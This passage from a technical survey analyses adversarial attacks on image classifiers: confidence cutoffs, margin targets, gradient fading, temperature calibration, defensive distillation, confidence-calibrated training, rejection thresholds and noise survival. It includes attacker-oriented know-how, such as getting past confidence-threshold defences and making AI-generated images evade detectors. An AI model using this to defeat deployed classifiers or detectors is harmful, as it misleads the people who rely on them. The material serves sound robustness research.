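A cutoff of p = 0.9 requires a margin of 2.20. The margin rises by 4 per unit of distance, so the input ends 2.20 / 4 = 0.55 past the boundary, for a total change of 1.05. That is about twice the change needed for the target label alone, but the input ends 55 times as far past the boundary. A cutoff of 0.99 requires a margin of 4.60, which puts the input 1.15 past the boundary, for a total change of 1.65.

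Each additional nine in the probability adds about 2.3 to the margin, or a little under 0.6 to the distance. But in 32-bit arithmetic, a two-class softmax returns exactly 1 once the margin exceeds about 17, so a cutoff on the logits can distinguish a margin of 20 from one of 40, but a cutoff on the probability can't.

### Requesting a margin with κ

The Carlini and Wagner attack, as described above, minimises

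‖δ‖₂² + c · max(−m(x + δ), −κ)

The second term falls as the margin m rises, until the margin reaches κ, and then stays constant.

When a solver that minimises this sum converges, it returns an input with a margin of κ or less. Suppose the margin were above κ. Shrinking the perturbation very slightly would keep the margin above κ, because logits change continuously with the input. The second term would stay the same and the perturbation would be shorter, so the total would be lower and the returned input couldn't have been a minimum.

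Whether the margin reaches κ depends on c. In the linear example with κ = 2.2, an input that has moved a distance s has margin −2 + 4s, and the attack minimises s² + c · max(2 − 4s, −2.2). The minimum is at s = 2c for c up to 0.525, which gives s = 1.05 and a margin of 2.2. Any larger c gives the same result. With c = 0.4, the minimum is at s = 0.8, where the input has the target label but a margin of only 1.2.

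The binary search that picks c has to count a run as successful only when the margin reaches κ. A search for the smallest c that changes the label would lower c to 0.25 and end at the boundary, as though κ were zero.

Li, Tondi and colleagues (2020) found in *Increased-confidence Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Counter-Forensics* that a standard implementation of the Carlini and Wagner attack did not always reach the requested margin κ, depending on the number of iterations and other settings. They changed the stopping rule so that the attack returns an input only if its margin exceeds κ and otherwise reports failure. PGD and the iterative gradient sign method, which have no κ parameter, can use the same test.

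Enhanced Targeted DeepFool can also reach its limit of 100 steps with the target label but a probability below the cutoff. Labib and colleagues define success by the label, so their success rates don't show how many inputs met the cutoff.

### How steadily does the target logit rise?

In the linear example, the margin rises at a constant rate, so it is easy to predict how much more perturbation a larger κ requires. Carlini and Wagner checked how close real networks come to being linear in this way. For the first 1,000 test images of both MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, they followed the straight line from the clean image to its adversarial version and recorded the target's logit along it. The logit was mostly linear, with a correlation above 0.9 between its value and the position on the line. The target's probability therefore follows an S-shaped curve that is flat near the clean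 image and steep around the boundary.

However, a correlation of 0.9 allows considerable curvature. If the logit rose with the square of the distance, its slope would increase from zero to twice the average, yet the correlation would still be 0.97. The test also covers only the target's logit, while the margin depends on the highest other logit too. In addition, the lines stop at the adversarial image. The test gives some support to linear estimates up to the boundary, but it is weaker evidence about how much further an attack must go to raise the margin from 0 to 10.

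### Why softmax gradients fade

An attack can continue past the boundary only while its gradient gives it a usable direction, and how long that lasts depends on the quantity it optimises. With two classes, the target's probability p rises at a rate of p(1 − p) per unit of margin, while the cross-entropy loss, −log p, falls at a rate of 1 − p. The margin changes at a rate of 1 everywhere.

| Margin | Rate for probability | Rate for cross-entropy | Rate for the margin |
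|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.00005 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 2.2 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 4.6 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.000000002 | 0.000000002 | 1 |

The probability's gradient is tiny far from the boundary on either side. For Carlini and Wagner's probability objective, it averaged 2⁻²⁰ around the clean image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, about 500,000 times larger. By contrast, the gradient of cross-entropy is near its maximum while a targeted attack is far from succeeding, and shrinks only after the attack succeeds.

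With K classes, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

∇(−log p_t) = −Σ_{i≠t} p_i (∇Z_t − ∇Z_i)

Each rival class contributes a term to the gradient that raises the target's logit relative to its own, weighted by the rival's probability. These weights add up to 1 − p_t, so the gradient shrinks as the target's probability approaches 1. *Logit Margin Matters* (Weng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) and *S⁴ST* (2024) both derive this result for the features that feed the network's last layer. *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2020) finds that the gradient is close to the full difference between another class's logit gradient and the target's in regions where that class dominates, and that the gradient's terms cancel almost completely where the target dominates.

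A loss built on logits has no such weights. The logit loss, −Z_t, has gradient −∇Z_t, and the gradient of the negative margin is the difference between two logit gradients. Either gradient can still be small where the network responds weakly to the input, but a high target probability doesn't make it small.

Weng and colleagues compared the losses in attacks on ResNet-50, averaging over 50 adversarial images. They measured the margin as the average gap between the target logit and the 20 highest other logits, so it is at least as large as the gap to the highest one. Under cross-entropy, the margin rose quickly in the first few iterations and then levelled off at around 10, after which all the leading logits fell together. Under the logit loss, the margin kept growing. The other classes' logits rose too, because this loss does not penalize them. Cross-entropy also kept raising the margin when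 they divided the logits by a constant, called the temperature, before computing the loss.

Fading has less effect on attacks such as PGD that use only the sign of the gradient, because a gradient of 0.00005 gives a step as long as one of 0.5. Rounding error can still affect these attacks. Yu and colleagues analyse the error in the computed gradient relative to its true size. For a successful targeted attack, that size includes the factor 1 − p, so the same rounding error becomes relatively larger as p approaches 1. If the gradient is too small for the computer to represent, its direction is lost. Carlini and Wagner saw this in networks with very large logits, where 32-bit arithmetic rounded the gradients to zero.

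Yu and colleagues avoid the problem by rescaling the logits before each step to keep the gradient factor as large as possible. With two classes, the rescaled margin is always about 1.28, or a probability of 0.78, whatever the original margin was. Their experiments measure how many images withstand an attack rather than the margin it reaches, so they don't directly show how much rescaling helps past the boundary.

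With a cutoff of 0.9, the cross-entropy gradient is still a tenth of its maximum when the attack stops, which is usually more than enough for the attack to make progress. An attacker who wants a margin of 20 should optimise the logits instead.

### When the attack can't reach the requested margin

Some models limit the margin that an attack can produce. In *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026) attacked a network that rates how confident a human would be that a CT scan of a plastic test body shows a small object. They varied κ in an untargeted version of the Carlini and Wagner attack. The success rate hardly changed up to a κ of about 0.5, then dropped sharply.

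They argue that the inputs found with a small κ already had a larger margin than requested, so raising κ excluded none of them, and that beyond 0.5 the optimiser could no longer produce the required margin. The second claim is plausible, but the first doesn't follow from the success rates. A converged solver removes any margin above κ, and the success rate would be just as flat if the attack reached each requested value exactly. Measuring the final margins would show whether they exceeded κ.

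The value of 0.5 is probably particular to this model. The model outputs a single score between 0 and 1, which Balli and colleagues convert into four classes with artificial logits, and a bounded score may leave little room for a large margin. Ordinary classifiers have allowed much larger margins. Li, Tondi and colleagues requested margins of up to 100 in attacks on one image-forensics network, and nearly every attack succeeded. An attack may also still be changing labels when its success rate falls sharply as κ rises, if the software counts a mislabeled input as a failure whenever its margin is below κ.

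### Equal margins at different distances

Even when an attack reaches κ exactly, the guarantee concerns the model's outputs. The distance past the boundary also depends on the gradient.

A second linear model with the same boundary but logits ten times as large gives the clean input a margin of −20 and has a gradient norm of 40. A probability of 0.9 still requires a margin of 2.20, but the attack now reaches that margin 0.055 past the boundary instead of 0.55. A disturbance of 0.06 straight back towards the boundary would undo this attack but not the one on the original model, even though both inputs met the same cutoff.

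Differences of this size occur in practice. Carlini and Wagner trained networks by defensive distillation, a method that inflates the logits. The absolute values of an input's logits summed to 482 on average, about 80 times the 5.8 in an ordinary network. Yet the average L2 perturbation needed to give a digit a random target label rose only from 1.76 to 2.2. A κ of 20 would therefore push an input deep into the target region of the ordinary network but leave it close to the boundary in the distilled one.

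Equal margins can also correspond to different distances within a single model. Ngnawé and colleagues give the exact distance to the boundary between classes i and j in the space of features that feeds the last layer. For L2 distance it is

(Z_i − Z_j) / ‖w_i − w_j‖₂

where w_i and w_j are the last layer's weight vectors for the two classes. The same gap in logits therefore represents a shorter distance when the two weight vectors are further apart, so the depth that κ buys can change with the choice of target class. In pixel space the slope also varies from one input to the next.

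If the margin's slope is at most L, an input that reaches the cutoff κ is at least κ/L from the decision boundary. With κ = 2.2 and L = 8, for example, this minimum distance is 0.275. Two inputs with the same margin can still lie at very different distances beyond the minimum, and Ngnawé and colleagues point out that a bounded slope doesn't ensure that the input with the larger margin is farther from the boundary.

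An attacker who wants a minimum distance past the decision boundary can continue the attack until the estimated distance reaches a chosen value. After each step, the attack can use gradients to estimate the distance to the boundary with every other class, as DeepFool does, and take the smallest. This estimate is linear, so it does not guarantee the actual distance.

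## How does calibration change what a confidence cutoff means?

The distance between the boundary and an adversarial input that just meets a cutoff of 0.9 depends on the scale of the logits, as in the example of the two linear models at the end of the last section. Engineers often change that scale deliberately so that a model's confidence matches how often it is right.

### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence equals its accuracy. Out of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, for example, 80 should be correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition as

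P(label is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p

No finite test set can check this at every value of p. The usual summary, the expected calibration error, therefore sorts the predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

calibration error = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |accuracy in bin b − mean confidence in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, and n is the total.

On CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues found that an old five-layer network was close to calibrated. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate, but its confidence was well above its accuracy. They suggest that this overconfidence arises because training can still lower the loss by raising the network's confidence once it labels nearly all its training images correctly.

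Confidence never exceeds 1, so in any bin it can exceed the accuracy by at most that bin's error rate. Over all the bins, overconfidence therefore adds at most the model's overall error rate to the calibration error.

### Temperature scaling

The most common way to recalibrate a trained network is to divide all its logits by one positive number, the temperature T, before the softmax:

p_i = exp(Z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(Z_j / T)

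A temperature T above 1 pulls the probabilities towards each other, and one below 1 pushes the largest towards 1. An engineer chooses T by minimising the average of −log p for the correct labels on images that the network hasn't trained on. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that this is an easy problem with a single solution, provided the network gets at least one of the images wrong. If it gets them all right, lowering T always improves the fit, so a calibration set that is too small can make an overconfident network more overconfident.

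Dividing every logit by the same positive number T leaves their order unchanged, so the predicted label stays the same for every input, clean or adversarial. The decision boundary and each input's distance from it therefore stay the same. The linear estimate of that distance doesn't change either, because T cancels when the margin is divided by the norm of its gradient.

Some recalibration methods can change labels. Matrix scaling, for example, can do so because it multiplies the logits by a matrix of fitted numbers. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only linear method of this kind that never changes them.

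### The same cutoff at different temperatures

In a two-class model, the target's probability is now 1 / (1 + exp(−m/T)), where m is still the margin in the original logits. To reach a cutoff p, the attack needs

m = T · log(p / (1 − p))

In the linear example, where the margin rises by 4 per unit of distance, a cutoff of 0.9 then requires:

| Temperature | Original margin | Distance past the boundary | Total distance moved |
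|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.055 | 0.555 |
| 1 | 2.20 | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 4.39 | 1.10 | 1.60 |

An input that has moved 1.05 has a target probability of 0.9 at T = 1 and 0.75 at T = 2. At T = 0.1, the probability is within a billionth of 1.

Recalibrating an overconfident network usually means dividing its logits by a temperature T above 1. Adversarial inputs made before the change keep their labels, so recalibration doesn't stop them. But a new attack with a cutoff of 0.9 on the recalibrated probabilities has to go further past the decision boundary than before. The attacker could avoid this by requiring a margin κ in the original logits instead, which doesn't depend on T. An attacker who sees only the probabilities can compute log p_t − log p_i, which equals (Z_t − Z_i)/T, but can't tell from that value alone whether the margin is large or the temperature is low.

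With more than two classes, temperature can also change which of two inputs has the higher target probability. Suppose that in a ten-class model, input A's target logit is 2 above one rival logit and the other rivals are negligible, while input B's target logit is 2.5 above all nine rivals. At T = 1, A's target probability is 0.88 and B's is 0.58, so a cutoff of 0.8 accepts A but not B, although B has the larger margin. At T = 0.2, both probabilities are above 0.9999, and B's is slightly higher.

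So 90 per cent confidence in one model isn't comparable to 90 per cent in another. Recalibrating both models solves part of the problem. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) compares models with and without temperature scaling, because differences in the scale of confidence can hide other trends. After scaling, 90 per cent should mean roughly the same accuracy on clean images in both models, but not necessarily the same distance past the boundary. Temperature scaling fits T to the outputs on clean images, and two models can give the same outputs on all of those images while their margins rise at very different rates between one image and another.

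### Defensive distillation

In one well-known defence, the effect of temperature on the logits looked like robustness. Defensive distillation has four steps:

1. Train a network with its logits divided by a high temperature T.
2. Record the probabilities it gives for each training image.
3. Train a second network of the same design to reproduce those probabilities, again dividing by T.
4. Use the second network with T set back to 1.

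The third step makes the logits large, because a two-class network needs a logit margin of 4.6T to give a class a probability of 0.99 during training. The fourth step removes the division by T, but the large margin remains. This is why the logits in Carlini and Wagner's distilled network were about 80 times as large as those in an ordinary one.

If the logits of the linear example were 80 times as large, the clean input would have a margin of −160 and a target probability of about 10⁻⁷⁰. In 32-bit arithmetic, this probability and its gradient both round to zero, so an attack that follows the gradient never changes the input. An untargeted attack that tries to lower the probability of the current label also fails, because that probability is so close to 1 that its gradient rounds to zero.

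Carlini and Wagner report that the defence cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95 per cent to 0.5 per cent in early tests, but their own attacks, which optimise the logit margin, succeeded on every image. On digits, their attacks needed perturbations only about a quarter longer than for an ordinary network, so most of the apparent protection came from the arithmetic of the earlier attacks.

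Distillation also makes a confidence cutoff nearly useless for moving an input away from the boundary. In the enlarged linear model, an attack with a cutoff of 0.9 stops 0.007 past the boundary, which is less than the 0.01 DeepFool reaches without a cutoff by lengthening its perturbation by 2 per cent. Even with a cutoff of 0.99, the input is only 0.014 past the boundary.

### Calibration on attacked inputs

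Guo and colleagues assume that the calibration images and the images the model later classifies come from the same distribution. An attacker violates this assumption by searching for inputs that the model gets wrong. Calibration is an average over typical inputs, so a model can be perfectly calibrated on clean images and still misclassify an attacker's inputs at any confidence.

If a test set contains only successful adversarial inputs, accuracy is zero in every bin, so the calibration error equals the average confidence, which depends on when the attacker stops. With two classes, stopping at the first success can give an error barely above 0.5, while a cutoff of 0.9 gives at least 0.9. For Labib and colleagues' attack on ImageNet photographs, the error on the successful inputs would be about 0.35 without a cutoff and 0.94 with a cutoff of 0.9. A model's reported calibration under attack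 therefore depends partly on the attack's stopping rule.

*The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* (Budhkar, Dhara and Sheth, 2026) measured calibration under attack for detectors that distinguish real photographs from AI-generated images. The attack changes only a strip at the top or bottom of a generated image. The strip covers 22 per cent of the image's height, and each pixel value in it changes by at most 16/255. The attack runs PGD through simulated resizing, compression and screenshots, so that the altered image still passes as real after it is shared online. The calibration error rose from 0.167 on clean images to 0.251 with the strip at the bottom and 0.237 with it at the top.

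Budhkar and colleagues call this a calibration collapse, although the detector was already poorly calibrated before the attack. It was right on 97 per cent of clean images, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.03 of its calibration error of 0.167 on those images. The rest must be underconfidence, meaning that its accuracy was higher than its predicted probabilities. They found it systematically overconfident under attack. If so, the rise in calibration error from 0.167 to 0.251 understates the change, because the error also switched direction.

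The measurements are, however, better evidence that calibration got worse under attack than of how much worse it got. In their overall results, the bottom-strip attack made 78 per cent of generated images pass as real. In their analysis of sampling error, which covers the same kind of detector and attack, the figure is 36 per cent.

### Rejecting low-confidence inputs

A system can reject any input whose highest predicted probability is below some threshold τ. This takes one pass through the model, whereas detectors that probe an input with noise need several.

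Such a rule tends to reject near-threshold inputs. In the linear example with τ = 0.9 at T = 1, an attack that stops at the label change reaches a probability of only 0.51, so the system rejects the input. An attacker who knows τ can use it as the attack's confidence cutoff. The resulting input is near-threshold in a new sense, because it only just qualifies for acceptance. A disturbance of 0.01 straight back towards the boundary lowers the probability to 0.896, and the system rejects the input even though it still has the target label.

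The effect of temperature on this defence depends on how the defender chooses τ. If τ stays at 0.9 while T rises from 1 to 2, the attacker needs twice the margin, but the system also rejects more clean inputs. Many defenders set τ so that a fixed share of clean inputs passes, such as 99 per cent. In a two-class model, temperature then changes every confidence but not their order, so τ shifts with them and the required margin stays the same.

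How well confidence separates clean from adversarial inputs depends on how the model was trained. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov et al., 2022) compares 71 adversarially trained models with ordinary versions of the same architectures. Overconfidence, defined as the average confidence on wrong predictions, was consistently lower in the adversarially trained models. Under PGD, the ordinary CIFAR-10 models were on average more confident when wrong than when right, so a confidence threshold would tend to keep wrong predictions and reject correct ones.

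The calibration errors that Grabinski and colleagues report are harder to interpret. On clean CIFAR-10 images, they average 0.67 for ordinary models and 0.19 for adversarially trained ones. The 0.67 can't be the average gap defined above, because ordinary networks misclassify less than about a tenth of these images and the paper describes them as very confident. Its formula covers a family of measures that includes the largest gap in any bin, so the reported figures may be closer to that. The paper concludes that adversarially trained models are less overconfident, but not better calibrated in general.

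Against Square Attack, which makes random changes to an input, confidence exposed adversarial inputs almost as well in ordinary models as in adversarially trained ones. Grabinski and colleagues take this as a sign that adversarially trained models have overfitted to gradient attacks like those used in their training. The result could instead come from the attacks' different stopping rules. Square Attack stops when the label changes, so its adversarial inputs should have low confidence in either kind of model. PGD usually runs for a fixed number of steps, which takes the input deep into the wrong region of an ordinary model. In an adversarially trained model, the same budget may barely get the input to the boundary, leaving it with low confidence. Running both attacks to the same confidence would show which explanation is right.

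### Training a model to be unsure

Recalibration applies the same temperature T to every input, so it can't lower a network's confidence on adversarial inputs while leaving it high on clean ones. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2019) introduced CCAT, which instead trains a network to become less confident as an input moves away from a clean image.

Half of each training batch is clean. For the other half, an attack looks for the perturbation within a budget ε that gives any wrong class the highest probability. Ordinary adversarial training would then ask the network for full confidence in the correct label. CCAT asks for a mixture, with weight λ on the correct label and 1 − λ spread evenly over all classes:

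λ = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞ / ε))^ρ

With ρ = 10, the value Stutz and colleagues used, the requested confidence drops quickly as the perturbation grows. At a tenth of the budget, λ is 0.35, which in a ten-class model means a probability of 0.41 for the correct label. At half the budget, λ is 0.001, so the network should give every class about the same probability. The aim is for confidence to stay low beyond ε and for kinds of perturbation not used in training.

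For each network, Stutz and colleagues set τ so that 99 per cent of correctly classified clean images pass. They then attacked the networks with up to seven methods per type of perturbation, most of them altered to maximise confidence in a wrong class, and kept the most confident result for each image. The table gives the percentage of wrong labels among the CIFAR-10 images that an attacker could get past the threshold:

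| Attack | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 15.5 | 6.7 |
| L∞, ε = 0.03 (used in training) | 100.0 | 62.7 | 68.4 |
| L∞, ε = 0.06 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 92.4 |
| L2, ε = 2 | 100.0 | 98.4 | 52.2 |
| L1, ε = 24 | 100.0 | 98.4 | 58.8 |
| L0, 10 pixels | 84.7 | 74.4 | 23.0 |

The ordinary network could also reject inputs, but this gave it no protection against the L∞, L2 and L1 attacks, because an attack that optimizes for high confidence can exceed τ as easily as it changes the label. CCAT was slightly worse than adversarial training against the attack both had trained on, but much better against L2, L1 and L0 attacks. Neither method gave much protection against L∞ attacks with the larger budget. On a dataset of house-number photographs, CCAT was better even against the attack used in training, at 39.1 per cent compared with 56.0 per cent for adversarial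 training.

The house-number results also show that CCAT is hard to attack thoroughly. Of 84 runs with different attacks and starting points, the best reached 23.6 per cent. All the runs combined reached 39.1 per cent, so different runs succeeded on different images, and more runs would probably have succeeded on additional ones. For the adversarially trained network, the best run reached 52.1 per cent and the combination 56.0 per cent.

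Like defensive distillation, CCAT could be hiding the gradients that lead to adversarial inputs rather than removing the inputs, because a network that gives nearly equal probabilities over a large region leaves an attack little gradient to follow. Stutz and colleagues guarded against this with restarts, long runs and several attacks that need no gradients, a much stronger test than distillation first received. The CCAT figures are still best read as minimum error rates, because a better attack could only raise them.

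### Setting the threshold on attacked inputs

A threshold that 99 per cent of clean inputs pass may let through few or many adversarial inputs. To limit how many get through, a defender can attack some inputs first and choose the threshold based on the results.

Hashmi, Elsayed and colleagues (2026), in *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication*, do this for a system that either certifies an image as authentic or gives no verdict. The system tries to reproduce the image with each known image generator and scores each attempt from 0 to 1, with higher scores for worse reproductions. It certifies the image only if the score for every generator reaches a threshold.

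Hashmi and colleagues set two thresholds for each generator. The "safety" threshold is the 99th percentile of the scores of unaltered generated images, so the system wrongly certifies at most 1 per cent of them. To set the stricter "security" threshold, they attack the same images with PGD, raising each score as high as they can with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, and take the 99th percentile again. For the generator SD3 Medium, the attack raised the threshold from 0.0365 to 0.038. An attacker who stops as soon as the score passes 0.0365 therefore gets no certificate from a system that uses the stricter threshold. Strong random noise alone brought generated images to 0.0366.

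With the same budget, PGD reduced all twenty existing detectors in the comparison to below 2 per cent accuracy. But the small rise in the threshold may mean either that the score is hard to manipulate or that the attack is weak because it has to work through a differentiable approximation of the reproduction process. In a separate test, Hashmi and colleagues generated 100 images from one prompt and attacked the one with the highest score. Its score rose only from 0.0148 to 0.0154, which fits either explanation. They acknowledge that a stronger optimiser or a different attack may exceed the threshold, and that nobody can anticipate every edit, such as splicing two images together.

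The method also certifies few images. Of 3,000 images from Reddit, only 61 scored above the safety threshold for SD3 Medium, and at most 61 can pass the security threshold.

In *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, Qian and Xing (2025) studied how well a threshold holds when the real attack differs from the one used to set it. The classifiers output a set of possible labels instead of one. The set contains every class whose probability reaches the threshold, which the defender chooses so that the set includes the correct label for, say, 90 per cent of inputs. This guarantee still applies if the defender calibrates on attacked images and the test images are attacked in the same way. Calibrating on a stronger attack lowers the threshold, so the sets include the correct label more often.

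In Qian and Xing's experiments, calibrating at one attack strength kept the share of correct sets between 88 and 92 per cent over a range of test strengths. Attacks outside that range pushed the share out of this band. They used only the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack, both to calibrate and to test. A multi-step attack with the same ε can usually lower the correct label's probability further, so matching ε alone may not be enough.

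The calibration attack's stopping rule matters for the same reason. Suppose a defender of the linear model calibrates on attacks that stop at the first success, finds target probabilities of about 0.51, and sets τ at 0.52. An attacker can get past this threshold by raising the target probability to just over 0.52. Hashmi and colleagues avoid this mistake by raising each calibration image's score as high as their attack can within the budget.

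## Do near-threshold inputs survive rounding, noise and compression?

An attack program usually outputs an image as high-precision numbers. Before another system can classify the image, somebody has to save it as a file, and may also compress, resize or print it. Each step changes the input a little, and even a small change can move an input that is just past the decision boundary back across it.

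### Rounding to whole pixel levels

An ordinary image file stores each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Carlini and Wagner ignore this during the search and round each value to the nearest whole number afterwards. They note that rounding makes the adversarial example slightly worse. If it undoes the attack, they repair the image with a greedy search over whole-number values, changing one pixel value at a time. Li and colleagues avoid this repair by testing a rounded copy during the attack.

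Rounding moves a pixel value by at most half a level, or 1/510. The linear example has sixteen pixels weighted +1 or −1, so if all sixteen rounding errors push the input back towards the boundary, the margin falls by 16/510, or about 0.03. The first-crossing input has a margin of 0.04, so it always survives rounding. The closest successful input that DDN finds on the same model has a margin of about 0.005, so rounding could push it back across the boundary.

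If the clean image already consists of whole levels and the attack changes a value by less than half a level, rounding restores the clean value exactly. The rounding error is then the reverse of the perturbation, so the errors don't mostly cancel across many pixels, as errors in random directions might.

This can easily happen with minimum-norm attacks on large images. Carlini and Wagner's average untargeted perturbation for Inception v3 has a length of 0.32. If it were spread evenly over the network's 268,203 pixel values, it would change each by 0.16 of a level, and rounding would erase it. Real perturbations are uneven, so the larger changes remain after rounding and the smaller ones vanish.

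In *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017) attacked networks that label every pixel of an image. Even when they limited the change to a quarter of an intensity level per pixel value, every network's score for matching the correct regions fell by at least 9 per cent. Saving those images in an ordinary format would have rounded most pixel values back to their originals. Rounding has much less effect on perturbations of several levels per pixel, which are typical of fixed-budget attacks.

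### Random noise at a flat boundary

Suppose somebody adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of an adversarial input that lies a distance d past a flat boundary. Noise parallel to the boundary doesn't bring the input any closer to it, so only the component at right angles matters. This component also has standard deviation σ, however many pixels there are. The input loses its label only if the component points towards the boundary and is longer than d, so

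probability of survival = Φ(d/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use the same geometry in the other direction: they start from how often noise makes a model mislabel a clean image, and calculate how far away the nearest error should be.

For the linear example, the formula gives these survival rates:

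| Noise σ | First crossing (d = 0.01) | Cutoff 0.9 (d = 0.55) | Cutoff 0.99 (d = 1.15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 0.5 | 51% | 86% | 99% |
| 2 | 50% | 61% | 72% |

An input on the boundary has a 50 per cent chance of surviving at every noise level, because half of all noise pushes it deeper into the target region. A confidence cutoff helps most when it moves the input past the boundary by a distance comparable to σ, the standard deviation of the noise. An input 1.28σ past the boundary survives 90 per cent of the time and one 2.33σ past it survives 99 per cent of the time, so going further adds at most one percentage point.

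The noise can be much longer than d. Its typical length is σ√n, where n is the number of pixel values, and nearly all of that length is parallel to the boundary. In an example from Ford and colleagues, noise with σ = 0.1 on the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image has a typical length of 5.54, but the error rate is only 1 per cent if the boundary is flat and 0.23 away. By the same arithmetic, an adversarial input 0.23 past a flat boundary would keep its label 99 per cent of the time under this noise, which is typically 24 times as long as that distance.

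Ford and colleagues tested how well the assumption of a flat decision boundary fits real networks by comparing each clean image's tolerance of noise with the distance to the nearest error PGD could find. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, most images fell close to the prediction. Adversarially trained models deviated the most, because the nearest errors PGD found were further away than the models' noise tolerance implied.

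One of their photographs, of a panda, shows how the fit can depend on the class. With noise of σ = 0.08, the model classified it as "miniature poodle" in 0.1 per cent of trials, which puts the boundary with that class 0.246 away if the boundary is flat. A targeted attack found it at 0.189, but an untargeted attack found another wrong class, "indri", only 0.024 away.

These measurements start from clean images, so they don't show whether the boundary also looks flat from an adversarial input on the other side, which is what matters for survival.

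### When survival falls below one half

An input on the target side of a single flat boundary survives at least 50 per cent of the time. A lower measured survival rate therefore means that the target region is narrow or that its boundary curves.

Noise in either direction can push an input out of a narrow region. If the input lies between two parallel flat boundaries, 0.01 from each, its chance of surviving Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 is 2Φ(0.02) − 1, or 1.6 per cent. With a single boundary at the same distance, the chance is 51 per cent.

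With thousands of pixels, even gentle curvature has a large effect because the sideways part of the noise is so long. Suppose the target region for a CIFAR-10 image is a ball of radius 10 and the adversarial input lies 1 unit inside it, so 9 from the centre. Noise with σ = 0.1 moves the input about 5.54, almost entirely sideways. Its new distance from the centre is about √(9² + 5.54²) = 10.6, outside the ball. The input therefore almost always loses its label, although the flat formula gives a survival probability of Φ(10), which is practically 1. Real boundaries are less extreme. Paiton and colleagues found that they curve both ways, so the effects partly cancel.

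*Towards Imperceptible and Robust Adversarial Example Attacks against Neural Networks* reports survival rates below 50 per cent. The experiment used attacks with random target classes on a CIFAR-10 classifier, then added noise and counted the inputs that kept their target label. The paper's attack raises the "probability gap", the target's probability minus the highest other probability, and continues after the label changes until it reaches a limit on visible change. The paper compares it with JSMA, iterative gradient sign and L-BFGS, an early attack that uses the optimiser of that name to search for a small perturbation.

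| Noise σ | Probability gap | JSMA | L-BFGS | Iterative gradient sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 98.5% | 98.3% | 86.8% | 82.5% |
| 0.10 | 94.0% | 88.5% | 82.0% | 79.5% |
| 0.15 | 77.8% | 68.8% | 62.6% | 64.0% |
| 0.20 | 68.5% | 55.1% | 50.8% | 42.5% |
| 0.25 | 62.0% | 33.2% | 28.6% | 21.5% |

With d estimated from the first row, the flat formula predicts 67 per cent survival in the last row for the probability-gap attack, close to the measured 62 per cent. For iterative gradient sign, it predicts 57 per cent, but the measured rate is 21.5 per cent. Using a single d is a simplification because the inputs vary in depth, but no mixture of depths past a flat boundary could bring average survival below 50 per cent.

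Noise with σ = 0.25 is severe, with a typical length of about 14 on these images. The network may give many images this noisy the same few labels, whatever they show. If so, the low rates describe its behaviour on very noisy images in general more than the region around each adversarial input.

The table also doesn't isolate the effect of the probability gap. The winning attack tends to change pixels in busy parts of the image, where changes are harder to see and count for less against the budget. That leaves more of the budget for helping the image withstand noise. On CIFAR-10, the attack needed an average of 52 units to reach the target label, out of a budget of 70. JSMA needed 92, so it can only have succeeded within the budget on its easier images. It still came second, and the paper attributes this to its few large pixel changes, which noise is less likely to cancel.

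### How much noise can an input tolerate?

Another approach is to fix the survival rate and find the noise level that gives it. *Persistent Classification* (Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues, 2024) defines an input's persistence as the largest noise level σ up to which at least a fraction γ of noisy copies keep the input's label. The paper mostly uses γ = 0.7. It estimates persistence by bisection on σ, classifying many noisy copies at each step.

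For a flat boundary, the condition Φ(d/σ) ≥ 0.7 gives a persistence of about 1.9d, where d is the distance to the boundary. In the linear example, persistence is 0.019 for the first crossing and 1.05 for the 0.9 cutoff. The clean input, which is 0.5 from the boundary on the other side, has a persistence of 0.95.

Bell and colleagues compared clean photographs of goldfinches with adversarial versions that various attacks had targeted at 28 other ImageNet classes. For PGD attacks on the classifier VGG16, average persistence was 0.0145 for the clean images and 0.0012 for the adversarial ones, so the adversarial images tolerated about a twelfth as much noise. On AlexNet, an older network, they tolerated about a third as much noise as the clean images.

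Low persistence could simply mean that the attacks stopped close to the boundary. To separate the effect of distance from that of the boundary's shape, Bell and colleagues measured persistence along the straight line from one goldfinch image to its adversarial version, labelled "indigo bunting". If the boundary were flat, points at equal distances on either side would tolerate equal noise. Instead, persistence dropped off around the point where the label changed, which they interpret as the boundary curving in favour of the original class. This is a single path, but the result is consistent with the survival rates below 50 per cent reported above.

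In the simplest networks, the order reversed. Bell and colleagues attacked a range of digit classifiers with L-BFGS:

| Network | Clean persistence | Adversarial persistence |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, strongest regularisation | 1.92 | 12.22 |
| One layer, weakest regularisation | 0.93 | 1.68 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Convolutional, 32 channels | 0.78 | 0.08 |
| Convolutional, 512 channels | 0.79 | 0.09 |

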